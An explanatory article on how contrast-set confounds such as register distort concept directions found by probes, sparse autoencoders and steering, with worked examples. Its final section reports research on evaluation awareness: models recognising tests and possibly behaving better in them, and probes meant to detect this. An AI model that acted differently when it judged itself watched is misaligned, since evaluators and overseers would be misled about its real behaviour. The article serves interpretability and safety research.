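# How the Design of Contrast Sets Decides Which Concepts Feature Discovery Finds

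## Contrast sets and how a concept is read from them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Many researchers try to match patterns in these activations with concepts that people recognise, such as honesty, danger or doubt. One common method uses a contrast set, which is two collections of text that should differ in a single concept. The researcher runs the model on both collections and takes the difference between their activations to represent the concept. Researchers have used contrast sets to build monitors for deception, to look for signs that a model recognises a test, and to change what a model writes.

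Two collections of text almost always differ in more than one way. Suppose the concept is doubt, and each side of the contrast set holds one sentence:

- With doubt: "It remains unclear whether the shipment will arrive before Friday."
- Without doubt: "Yeah, it's gonna get here Friday, no worries."

Only the first sentence expresses doubt, but it is also much more formal than the second, and the model's activations will probably differ for both reasons. Subtracting one set of activations from the other therefore gives a list of numbers that mixes doubt with formality and some smaller differences, such as the comma and the word "before". We can't tell from the numbers alone which part comes from which difference.

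Formality is one aspect of register, the pattern of words and grammar typical of a situation such as conversation or academic writing. The linguist Douglas Biber identified several other dimensions of register. Register is a confound here because it varies with the intended concept.

### From two sets of text to a direction

An activation with a few thousand entries is a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space which a researcher takes to stand for a concept. The simplest way to get one is the difference of means:

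d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over the positives, the half of the contrast set that has the concept, and μ₋ is the average over the negatives, the half that lacks it. To read the concept in a new text with activation x, one computes the dot product x·d or the cosine between x and d. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write roughly two million short stories and computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. They treat the pair as the unit because a concept such as honesty yields a different vector when it is set against a different opposite.

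A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict the label from the activation:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions fit the labels, and w then serves as the direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a longer route. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, slightly simplified, it has two steps:

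z = f(xE + e), x̂ = zD + b

The list z holds the strength of every dictionary entry, f sets weak strengths to zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries in use. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry together with its strength on each token. Jørgensen and Hansen use the rows of D as the features' directions because the encoder weights E may reflect more than the signal of interest.

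SAE training uses no labels, so it may look as if this method escapes the contrast set. It usually comes back in afterwards, when the researcher has to pick a handful of features out of thousands. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ranked each feature i by

| mean of zᵢ over positives − mean of zᵢ over negatives |

and kept the k features with the largest values. This is the difference of means again, one dictionary entry at a time.

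Finally, a direction can go back into the model. Steering adds it to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. If d is the doubt direction, the text should become more doubtful. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *AutoLexSteer* and warn that the two halves of a contrast set often also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, so the vector may encode those differences instead of the concept.

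### Adding a register gap to a concept gap

How badly does this distort the direction? A small model gives an idea. Let u be a vector of length 1 along which activations move when a text expresses doubt, and v a vector of length 1 along which they move when it is formal. Assume that u and v are perpendicular. Doubt shifts the activation by c along u, and formality shifts it by r along v. If every doubtful text in the contrast set is formal and every other text is casual, the difference of means is

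d = cu + rv

and its cosine with the concept is c / √(c² + r²).

Now let c = 1 and r = 3. These numbers are invented, but the register gap could plausibly be larger than the concept gap, since register affects nearly every word of a text while doubt may depend on only two or three. The cosine with doubt is then 1/√10, or 0.32, and the cosine with register is 3/√10, or 0.95. The direction the researcher has labelled "doubt" is mostly formality, and steering with it would move the text three times as far in formality as in doubt.

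Real contrast sets are rarely so lopsided. Let p be the share of formal texts among the positives and q the share among the negatives. The average of the positive half then sits pr along v, the average of the negative half sits qr along v, and the subtraction gives

d = cu + (p − q)rv

When 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are formal, the register gap shrinks from 3 to 2.4, and the cosine with doubt rises only to 0.38. A set in which one text in ten breaks the pattern is therefore nearly as bad as one with no exceptions. At 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.86. When the two shares are equal, whether at 50% or 90%, the gap is zero and the cosine is 1.

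We can use the same toy model to calculate the result of a test on new texts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5. The values in the table come from scoring each text by x·d and ignoring random scatter.

| Formal texts, positives / negatives | Register gap | Cosine with doubt | AUROC on new texts with the same mix | AUROC with all four combinations equally common |
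|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 3 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90% / 10% | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth column shows the result of the usual held-out test, in which the researcher builds the direction from some of the texts and scores the rest. The direction in the first row gets a perfect score, although it is mostly formality. The 90/10 direction scores higher than the 60/40 direction (0.99 against 0.84) but points much further from doubt, so a researcher who used held-out scores to choose between those two contrast sets would choose the wrong one.

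The last column uses a crossed design, a data set with every combination of the two properties. It adds sentences like "No clue if it'll get here by Friday" and "The shipment will arrive on Friday." With the direction from the first row, the casual doubtful sentence scores 1 and the formal confident one scores 9, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. The held-out score alone therefore can't show which property the detector tracks. A crossed design is one of several remedies.

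### Why more examples do not help

Using more texts reduces sampling error and brings the measured difference closer to cu + (p − q)rv, but this is the wrong vector unless p equals q.

A classifier can work well long before its direction is stable, as the data of Scherbakov and colleagues show. With 8 stories on each side, two vectors from independent samples agreed at a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, though each already separated new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. With 128 stories the agreement was 0.91 to 0.93, and vectors from two separate halves of the full thousand agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) accordingly measures probe accuracy and agreement between independently extracted directions separately. Even high agreement doesn't show that a direction is correct, because a consistent error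 would also produce it.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the direction for a concept, whether a prompt announces a test, depends on the tasks and how much on the wording. Noël wrote six framings (wordings placed around a task) that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped identical task text in each. Directions built from the same pair of framings on different tasks agreed at a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs agreed at 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction at a cosine of 0.99. In a design like this, adding a thousand tasks would barely refine the direction and would not reduce the much larger effect of the wording.

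Extra examples can add a confound. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors from 1 to 10 real spam messages and had a language model write more. For their five best probes, doubling the positives with generated messages helped about as much as doubling the real ones. At ten and twenty times the original number, performance got worse, and they suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style. This is plausible because only the positive half contained machine-written text. They also noticed that some generated messages were very similar, so a lack of variety may be part of the explanation.

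### When the test data share the confound

One of the 113 classification tasks used by Kantamneni and colleagues is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT-3.5 wrote a text, and in its data set authorship is confounded with final punctuation. A single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but the feature responds mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts more often end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which matters because the researchers read activations at the last token. The test texts came from the same source and ended the same way, so the score stayed high. The problem was not specific to the SAE, since an ordinary probe on the raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

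Some of these cases can be caught with a surface baseline, which is a classifier that uses only words, lengths or layout and nothing from the model. Noël trained one on word counts for a widely used set of 400 prompts labeled "testing" or "deployment", and it recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe on the same prompts may still detect more than surface wording, but a high score is weak evidence that it does.

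Changing the kind of text at test time is more informative. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one genre, one language or one of their two story generators when they built each vector, then tested on what they had left out. Median AUROC stayed at 0.993 or above. Because both stories in a pair also shared the same setup, genre and language, those properties can't explain the result. The result could still reflect anything that both generators do when they write, say, the deceptive character but not the honest one. Further tests on real chats and web pages are evidence that the result isn't purely an artefact of synthetic stories, though a stylistic habit that accompanies a concept in fiction may accompany it in real text too.

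Researchers can sometimes reverse the correlation between a confound and the concept they are studying. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". True statements of this form also tend to be more probable as text, and for the model LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63. A direction that tracks probable text would therefore do well on new statements without "not" and fail on the negated ones.

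### What a trained probe does differently

The difference of means uses only the two averages. A trained probe also accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction, which can help or hurt.

Two properties are easier to separate when the contrast set contains exceptions, such as casual texts in the mostly formal half. Marks and Tegmark describe a corrected version of the difference of means that amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. It replaces d with Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each half. This gives less weight to directions in which texts with the same label differ a lot. Suppose the texts in the worked example also have random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 along both u and v. With 90% and 10% formal texts, the variance within each half is 0.25 along the doubt direction and 1.06 along the register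 direction, because each half mixes formal and casual texts. Dividing each gap by its variance gives 4 for doubt and about 2.3 for register, and the cosine with doubt rises from 0.38 to 0.87. With 100% and 0%, the variance is 0.25 in both directions and the cosine stays at 0.32, because no reweighting can separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

It hurts because most probes also penalise large weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this penalty pushes probes toward directions with high overall variance, where a small weight already changes the score a lot. Its simulation resembles the doubt example. One feature carries the label, and a second feature, five times larger, agrees with the label 90% of the time. Given enough irrelevant dimensions, ordinary logistic regression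 relied on the large feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, removed most of the problem. On real data the gain depended on the task. The worst-served group gained 13.5 percentage points in a benchmark of bird photographs, but the gain was not statistically significant in the one text benchmark, where the misleading cue was the presence of negation words.

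A probe can use a confounding feature even when the concept alone would classify every text correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for the max-margin classifier, a standard type of probe that maximizes the gap between the two classes. If the correlated feature separates the texts closest to the boundary, using it widens the gap, so the classifier gives it some weight.

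Trained probes and differences of means can give different directions even when there is no confound. If a second feature varies independently of the label but its direction is not perpendicular to the concept's, logistic regression tilts the probe's direction away from that feature to keep it from disturbing the prediction. The tilted direction classifies well, but it is no longer the direction in which the concept moves the activations. This is one reason the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering.

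### The earlier debate about probes

A probe that labels parts of speech accurately may have read the grammar from the model's activations, or it may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the model.

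Others disputed the design of control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that random labels make a task unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the length of the shortest code that can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

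Control tasks guard against memorisation, but a register confound doesn't involve memorisation. Formality is present in the activations, so a probe that picks it up is reading something the model computed. Noël adapted the control task to the difference of means by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. A real direction should score higher than these scrambled ones. But the flipping removes the register gap along with the concept gap, so passing the test shows only that the two halves of the pairs differ systematically in some way.

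The term "contrast set" has a second meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a test set of small edits to existing examples, which shows whether a model's answers change when they should. These sets test a model's behaviour and are not used to extract a direction.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the debate, Belinkov (2021) wrote that a good probe score shows that a property correlates with the activations, but not whether the model uses it. He also noted that a data set is an imperfect stand-in for the task it represents, and that hardly anyone had studied how the size and composition of the probing data affect the result.

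## How linguists measure register

To find out whether register explains a direction, a researcher must first measure how much the two halves of the contrast set differ in register. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting its features in large collections of text, have measured such differences since the 1980s. Their standard method reduces each text to a handful of scores.

### Register, genre, style and formality

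*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019), a survey of how computational researchers treat register, adopts Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad's definition of a register as a language variety "associated with a particular situation of use". The situation defines the register, and the linguistic features follow from it. For example, people in conversation use many contractions and often say "you" because they are talking to someone in real time and can't edit what they have said.

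Genre has more to do with the structure of a whole text. A letter opens with a greeting and closes with a signature, and an exam question may end in a list of lettered options. Argamon reports the view that register appears mainly in words and grammar, and genre mainly in the structure of the discourse. Style is a looser term. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for patterns that may belong to a person, a group or a domain, so two reporters can write in the same register and still differ in style. Formality is only one aspect of register.

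Argamon criticises many computational studies for using "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably. The distinction matters for contrast sets because counting pronouns and passives won't show that only one half of a set has lettered answer options.

Systemic functional linguistics, the school founded by Michael Halliday, describes the situation itself. In the version that Argamon takes from the linguist J. R. Martin, three variables determine the register of a text:

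- Field is the type of activity and its subject, such as diagnosing an illness or selling a car.
- Tenor is the relationship between speaker and audience, including their social roles.
- Mode is how the text is organised and transmitted, for example by telephone or in a printed leaflet.

Speaker role is part of tenor. In a chat with a language model, the user mostly asks and the assistant mostly explains, so the two write differently. If every positive text in a contrast set is an assistant turn and every negative text is a user turn, the two halves differ in tenor even when they discuss the same subject.

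### From 67 counts to a few dimensions

Field, tenor and mode describe a situation without measuring it. Biber's multidimensional analysis, published in 1988 as *Variation across Speech and Writing*, works from the text instead. According to *Dimensions of English*, a University of Bamberg online course on the method, Biber drew on a corpus of about 500 written texts from 15 genres, another of 87 spoken texts, and a collection of personal and professional letters, together covering 23 registers.

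The analysis begins with counting. For each text, a program counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives, and converts each count into a rate:

r = 1000 × count / number of words

Nouns are common in any text and WH-questions are rare, so raw rates are hard to compare. Standardising puts them on the same scale:

z = (r − m) / s

Here m is the feature's average rate in the reference corpus, and s is its standard deviation. A z of 2 means that the feature's rate in the text is two standard deviations above the average.

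Factor analysis then looks for groups of features that rise and fall together. It models each standardised rate as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, the factors, plus a remainder:

zⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + eⱼ

The weight λⱼₖ is the loading of feature j on factor k. On Biber's first factor, contractions have a loading of 0.90 and private verbs (verbs for mental states, such as "think" and "feel") have a loading of 0.96. If this factor were the only link between the two features, their correlation across texts would be 0.90 × 0.96, or about 0.86. Nouns have a loading of −0.80, so under the same assumption their correlation with contractions would be −0.72, and a text with many contractions tends to have few nouns.

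Factor analysis does not show what the factors mean. *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from Biber's book, assumes that features occur together because they serve the same communicative function. The linguist therefore looks for a function that the features on a factor share and names the dimension after it. This requires judgement and is harder for factors with few features.

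The last step is to score each text:

D = sum of z over the positive features − sum of z over the negative features

This version weights every feature equally. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that weights the features by their published loadings. Researchers can then check their interpretation of a dimension by averaging the scores within each register. For example, fiction should score highest on a dimension named "narrative".

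| Dimension | Typical features | Highest registers | Lowest registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | private verbs, contractions; negative: nouns, long words | telephone and face-to-face conversation | official documents, academic prose, press reports |
| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | past tense, third-person pronouns | romance and other fiction | broadcasts, hobby writing |
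| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "which" or "who"; negative: adverbs of time and place | official documents, professional letters | broadcasts, telephone conversation |
| 4. Openly argumentative or not | infinitives, "will" and "would", conditionals | professional letters, editorials | broadcasts, press reviews |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract | passives, linking words such as "therefore" | academic prose, official documents | telephone and face-to-face conversation |

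Some accounts list seven dimensions and others six. Biber's analysis produced seven factors, and the University of Bamberg course includes all of them. The sixth consists of four kinds of features, mostly clauses that begin with "that", and is typical of speeches. Only one feature, the verbs "seem" and "appear", loads most strongly on the seventh, and its loading is a weak 0.35. Researchers who want dimensions they can interpret with some confidence therefore usually stop at six, and many drop the sixth as well. Nieth and colleagues describe six dimensions but print a table of loadings with seven.

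None of the dimensions simply measures formality. Most people would call both professional letters and academic prose formal, yet professional letters score highest on the fourth dimension and academic prose scores slightly below zero. On the first dimension, professional letters score near the middle and academic prose scores far lower. A researcher who matches the two halves of a contrast set for formality may therefore still leave a large register gap between them.

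Argamon considers these dimensions fairly general because studies of other corpora have found similar ones. Alkiek and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to a corpus of web texts. One component closely matched Biber's first dimension, the contrast between involved and informational text, but another combined narrative with personal opinion, which Biber's dimensions separate. The first dimension therefore seems safer to apply to new texts than the others.

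### Involved and informational text

The first dimension has 23 positive features and five negative ones. The strongest positive features after private verbs are the omission of "that" (as in "I think he left"), contractions, present-tense verbs and second-person pronouns. Weaker ones include emphatics such as "really", hedges such as "sort of", and questions with "what" or "why". The negative features are nouns, long words, prepositions, a varied vocabulary, and adjectives before a noun.

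The University of Bamberg course explains the grouping by a text's purpose and how it is produced. People who talk about their feelings and react to each other need pronouns, questions and verbs of thinking. They also have little time to plan, which favours short forms and vague words. A writer who wants to inform and can revise the text packs more into each phrase, using nouns, prepositions and adjectives.

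A text's purpose and the way it is produced usually go together, but interviews combine an informational purpose with real-time speech. They score between conversation, at about 35, and academic prose, at about −15. Personal letters score about 20, above interviews and public conversations, so the dimension does not simply separate speech from writing.

### A worked example

Here are two invented texts of 40 words each, with the same content:

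- Conversational: "I think the bridge really isn't safe. They looked at it on Monday and it's got cracks all over, so now it's closed and you can't drive across it. You can still walk, but I guess you'll have to wait."
- Academic: "The bridge appears to be structurally unsafe. An inspection on Monday identified extensive cracking across the entire structure, and the bridge is consequently now closed to vehicular traffic. Access for pedestrians remains possible, although a period of delay is likely."

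The table applies a simplified version of the first dimension that has three positive and three negative features. One occurrence in 40 words is a rate of 2.5 per 100 words. The reference means and standard deviations are invented, so the scores only illustrate the procedure and aren't comparable with Biber's.

| Feature | Sign | Reference rate per 100 words (standard deviation) | Conversational: count, z | Academic: count, z |
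|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | + | 2 (1) | 2, 3.0 | 0, −2.0 |
| Contractions | + | 2.5 (2.5) | 5, 4.0 | 0, −1.0 |
| Second-person pronouns | + | 1.5 (1.5) | 3, 4.0 | 0, −1.0 |
| Nouns | − | 17.5 (5) | 3, −2.0 | 11, 2.0 |
| Prepositions | − | 10 (2.5) | 3, −1.0 | 5, 1.0 |
| Adjectives before a noun | − | 5 (2.5) | 0, −2.0 | 3, 1.0 |

The conversational text scores (3 + 4 + 4) − (−2 − 1 − 2) = 16. The academic text scores (−2 − 1 − 1) − (2 + 1 + 1) = −8. They are 24 points apart, although both report the same facts with about the same degree of doubt.

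Scores for such short texts are unstable. One more private verb would raise the conversational score by 2.5 points, but by only 0.25 in a text of 400 words. Nieth and colleagues put the minimum for stable measurements at about 400 tokens. Many contrast sets consist of single sentences, and for these only the average over all the sentences in one half of the set is informative.

### Auditing a contrast set

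A researcher can audit a contrast set by scoring every text on each dimension and comparing the two halves:

g = (average D of the positives − average D of the negatives) / s_D

The denominator s_D is the standard deviation of the scores within the halves, so g is the gap in units of ordinary variation between texts. The reference means m cancel in the subtraction, so the reference corpus matters only through the standard deviations s, which set the relative weight of each feature.

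Suppose the texts with doubt average −6 on the simplified first dimension, the texts without doubt average 10, and the standard deviation within each half is 8. Then g is −2. If the scores in both halves are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC of the register score alone is Φ(|g| / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap |g| of 2 gives 0.92, so the score alone is enough to guess a text's label quite well. A gap of 1 gives 0.76, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.64. With 100 texts in each half, chance alone produces gaps of around 0.14, so a measured gap of 0.2 is weak evidence of a real difference.

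Checking one dimension at a time can miss a difference spread across several. If the halves differ by 0.5 on each of five independent dimensions, the combined gap is √(5 × 0.25), or 1.12, and the AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.79. The audit therefore also needs a classifier that predicts the label from all the scores together, tested on texts it wasn't trained on. Both members of a matched pair should go on the same side of the train-test split. A second classifier can use the 67 separate rates, since a difference in one feature may disappear when the rates are summed into dimension scores.

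Some concepts are expressed by words that are also register features. Private verbs, hedges and possibility modals such as "might" can all express doubt, and they all count toward the involved end of the first dimension. The doubtful half of a contrast set may look more conversational for this reason alone. One remedy is to rescore the texts without those features. The two bridge texts are still 19 points apart without the private verbs, so most of their gap has another source.

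As with any surface baseline, a high AUROC doesn't prove that the extracted direction follows register, and a low one is reassuring only about the features the program counted. Biber's features are local properties of words and grammar, so the audit would miss the final punctuation that confounded Kantamneni and colleagues' authorship detector. It therefore needs to be combined with other checks.

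No published study appears to have applied Biber's full feature set to the contrast sets of interpretability research. The closest parallel to this audit is by Nieth and colleagues, who trained a logistic regression on the 67 features to tell human texts from model-written ones. On a held-out fifth of the texts, its AUROC was between 0.970 and 0.999 within each of five registers. A single classifier for all five scored lower, at 0.949, presumably because the differences between human and machine text vary with the register.

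### Tools for counting the features

Counting 67 features by hand would take far too long, and for many years the software to do it was hard to obtain. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* notes that Biber's program is still not available to the wider research community, although his 1988 book describes its algorithms in detail. Several researchers have built replacements, including a program by Andrea Nini that places a text or corpus on Biber's dimensions and identifies the closest text type.

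Alkiek and colleagues released two newer tools. One, BiberPlus, is a Python library that parses each sentence and applies hand-written rules to find 96 features, including Biber's original 67. It can count every occurrence of a feature or record only whether the feature is present in each chunk of text. If a 500-token text is split into five chunks and a feature occurs in two of them, the second method gives 0.4. The developers recommend this method for short texts, where exact rates vary too much.

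Neurobiber replaces the rules with a neural network that predicts which of the 96 features are present. The developers trained it on about 32 million chunks of text that BiberPlus had labelled. On new chunks, its average F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.97. The score measures agreement with BiberPlus, so the network has probably learned the rules' mistakes too.

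Neurobiber processes about 117,000 tokens per second. In the developers' test, it was 56 times as fast as Nini's program, partly because it ran on a graphics card and Nini's program ran on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a contrast set of 10,000 texts with 100 tokens each would take about nine seconds. However, Neurobiber records only whether a feature appears in a chunk, so a chunk with one contraction gets the same value as a chunk with five, and the conversational bridge text would lose much of its distinctiveness. Most contrast sets are small enough for BiberPlus, so exact counts are usually practical, at least for the longer texts.

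The audit also needs reference values. R Documentation's *Biber's (1988) register features for the British National Corpus* describes a table of the rates of 65 features in every text of that corpus, from which means and standard deviations can be computed. Programs differ somewhat in how they count features. Nieth and colleagues discarded the grammatical labels supplied with their conversation corpus and retagged it, so that the same software processed all their texts. The two halves of a contrast set also need to be processed with the same software.

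### The register of model-written text

Researchers often have a language model write their contrast sets, and model-written text has register features of its own. Nieth and colleagues measured these features in seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took human texts from five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news. Each model received a description of the situation, such as the topic and the speakers, and wrote its own version.

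The researchers compared collections of texts using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity of texts within each collection minus the similarity between the collections. In theory, it is zero only when both collections have the same distribution of features. Two samples of human text almost always differed by less than 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from human texts by more than this in every register, and by the widest margin in conversation. Including up to three human examples in the prompt brought some models closer to the human texts, but none matched them.

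The conversations written by the models were less involved than real ones on Biber's first dimension. In all five registers, the models used longer words than people did. With few exceptions, they also used more nominalisations (nouns such as "investigation" made from verbs or adjectives) and more participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd" in "smiling at the crowd, she left". A model that writes the casual half of a contrast set may therefore produce text that is less casual than the researcher intended. In four of the five registers, the models' texts also varied less than human ones.

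Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may be one cause. Nieth and colleagues cite *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025), in which models continued passages of human text. A Llama model without instruction tuning came much closer to human writing than the tuned version. The study also found the same excess of nominalisations and participial clauses, so this pattern doesn't depend on one way of prompting.

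The models in these studies are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may write differently. But classifiers like the one described above suggest that if people wrote one half of a contrast set and a model wrote the other, register alone could reveal the label. This may have happened with the generated spam of Tyagi and Heimersheim. Having one model write both halves should remove most of the problem, because shared patterns cancel in the subtraction. Using two different models is riskier, since Nieth and colleagues found that models from the same family write alike and that the Gemma models differ clearly from the rest.

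Even a single model changes register with the prompt. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of countries, for instance by which has the more interesting culture. The models reasoned in writing before they chose. Some prompts presented the task as a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script, while a "neutral" prompt contained only the question. The researchers measured six markers of formality in the reasoning: words of Latin origin, long words, nominalisations, passives, phrases such as "according to", and the absence of contractions.

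The neutral prompt produced formal prose, close to the news articles and school essays. The Reddit posts and video scripts had five to ten times as many contractions. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "seems" were most frequent under the neutral prompt, at up to 1.8% of words. In overall vocabulary, the neutral texts were nearly identical to the news articles and furthest from the video scripts. The evidence covers only one kind of task and a few hand-picked markers, not Biber's full set.

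This is still a warning for anyone who pairs a special prompt with a plain one. If a researcher asks a model to answer questions as a carefree character and uses its default answers as the negatives, the default answers are likely to be more formal and contain more hedges.

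## Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Developers test a model before release and assume that it will behave in much the same way afterwards. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, the results will look too good. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

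The usual way to measure evaluation awareness is to have a second language model read the reasoning and count remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of these remarks on safety tests with the rate in real traffic, since a higher rate on the tests suggests that they look contrived. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show how much recognition and remarks can differ. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models, so counting remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had declined.

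When a model doesn't say whether it thinks it is being tested, researchers can ask it directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. But the question itself may introduce the idea of a test, and the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working on the task. Activations recorded during the task might show this, which is why researchers build probes for evaluation awareness.

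### Exams on one side, chats on the other

A probe needs examples of tests and of ordinary use. The convenient choice is to take tests from public benchmarks and ordinary use from logs of real conversations. Here is an invented example of each:

- Test: "Which of the following removes a red wine stain from cotton most effectively? (A) Cold water and salt (B) Hot water (C) Olive oil (D) Vinegar and flour"
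- Ordinary use: "hey I spilled wine on my shirt, what do I do"

The two prompts differ in purpose, but also in format, genre, register and length. In real data sets the topics differ too, because few people ask a chatbot about the boiling point of an unnamed liquid. A probe that detected any one of these differences would separate the two sets.

The 400 prompts that Noël's word-count classifier separated almost perfectly are a widely used part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). The testing half consists of artificial multiple-choice questions, which the classifier identified by words such as "choice" and "choices". The deployment half consists of real user requests, which it identified by words such as "write", "message" and "me". Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) still used the set in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*.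 They built their probe on 280 of the prompts and tested it on the other 120, where it reached an AUROC of 0.814.

Writing style can also distort answers to the direct question. Li and colleagues had six models each produce transcripts of ordinary use, then had all six judge them. Since every transcript showed ordinary use, which model wrote it should have made no difference to the judgements, but it explained 11.25% of their variance. All six judges rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of the style of the text and less because of the users' tasks.

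### Four combinations of format and purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by filling in all four combinations:

| | Purpose: test | Purpose: ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Chat requests rewritten as exam questions |
| Free text | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | Chat requests as users wrote them |

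The chat requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Their median length was 113 characters, compared with 248 for the exam questions, so a probe could have told the two apart by length alone. Devbunova therefore sorted the exam questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each set.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then decided which chat requests could become exam questions and rewrote those. For the multiple-choice version, it had to provide exactly four options, keep the original task and avoid any mention of a test. Some rewrites already had an answer filled in, which hid part of the effect. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

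The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. A "standard" probe was trained only on exam questions and ordinary chat requests, as in earlier work. A "paired" probe was trained on all four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Probe | Exam questions | MuTual lines | Chat requests | Chat requests in exam format |
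|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies by format, so it scores very well on the two kinds of text it was trained on and is wrong almost every time on the other two. The pattern was nearly the same at every layer Devbunova reports. It matches the 100%/0% row of the doubt example, where the two properties always occurred together.

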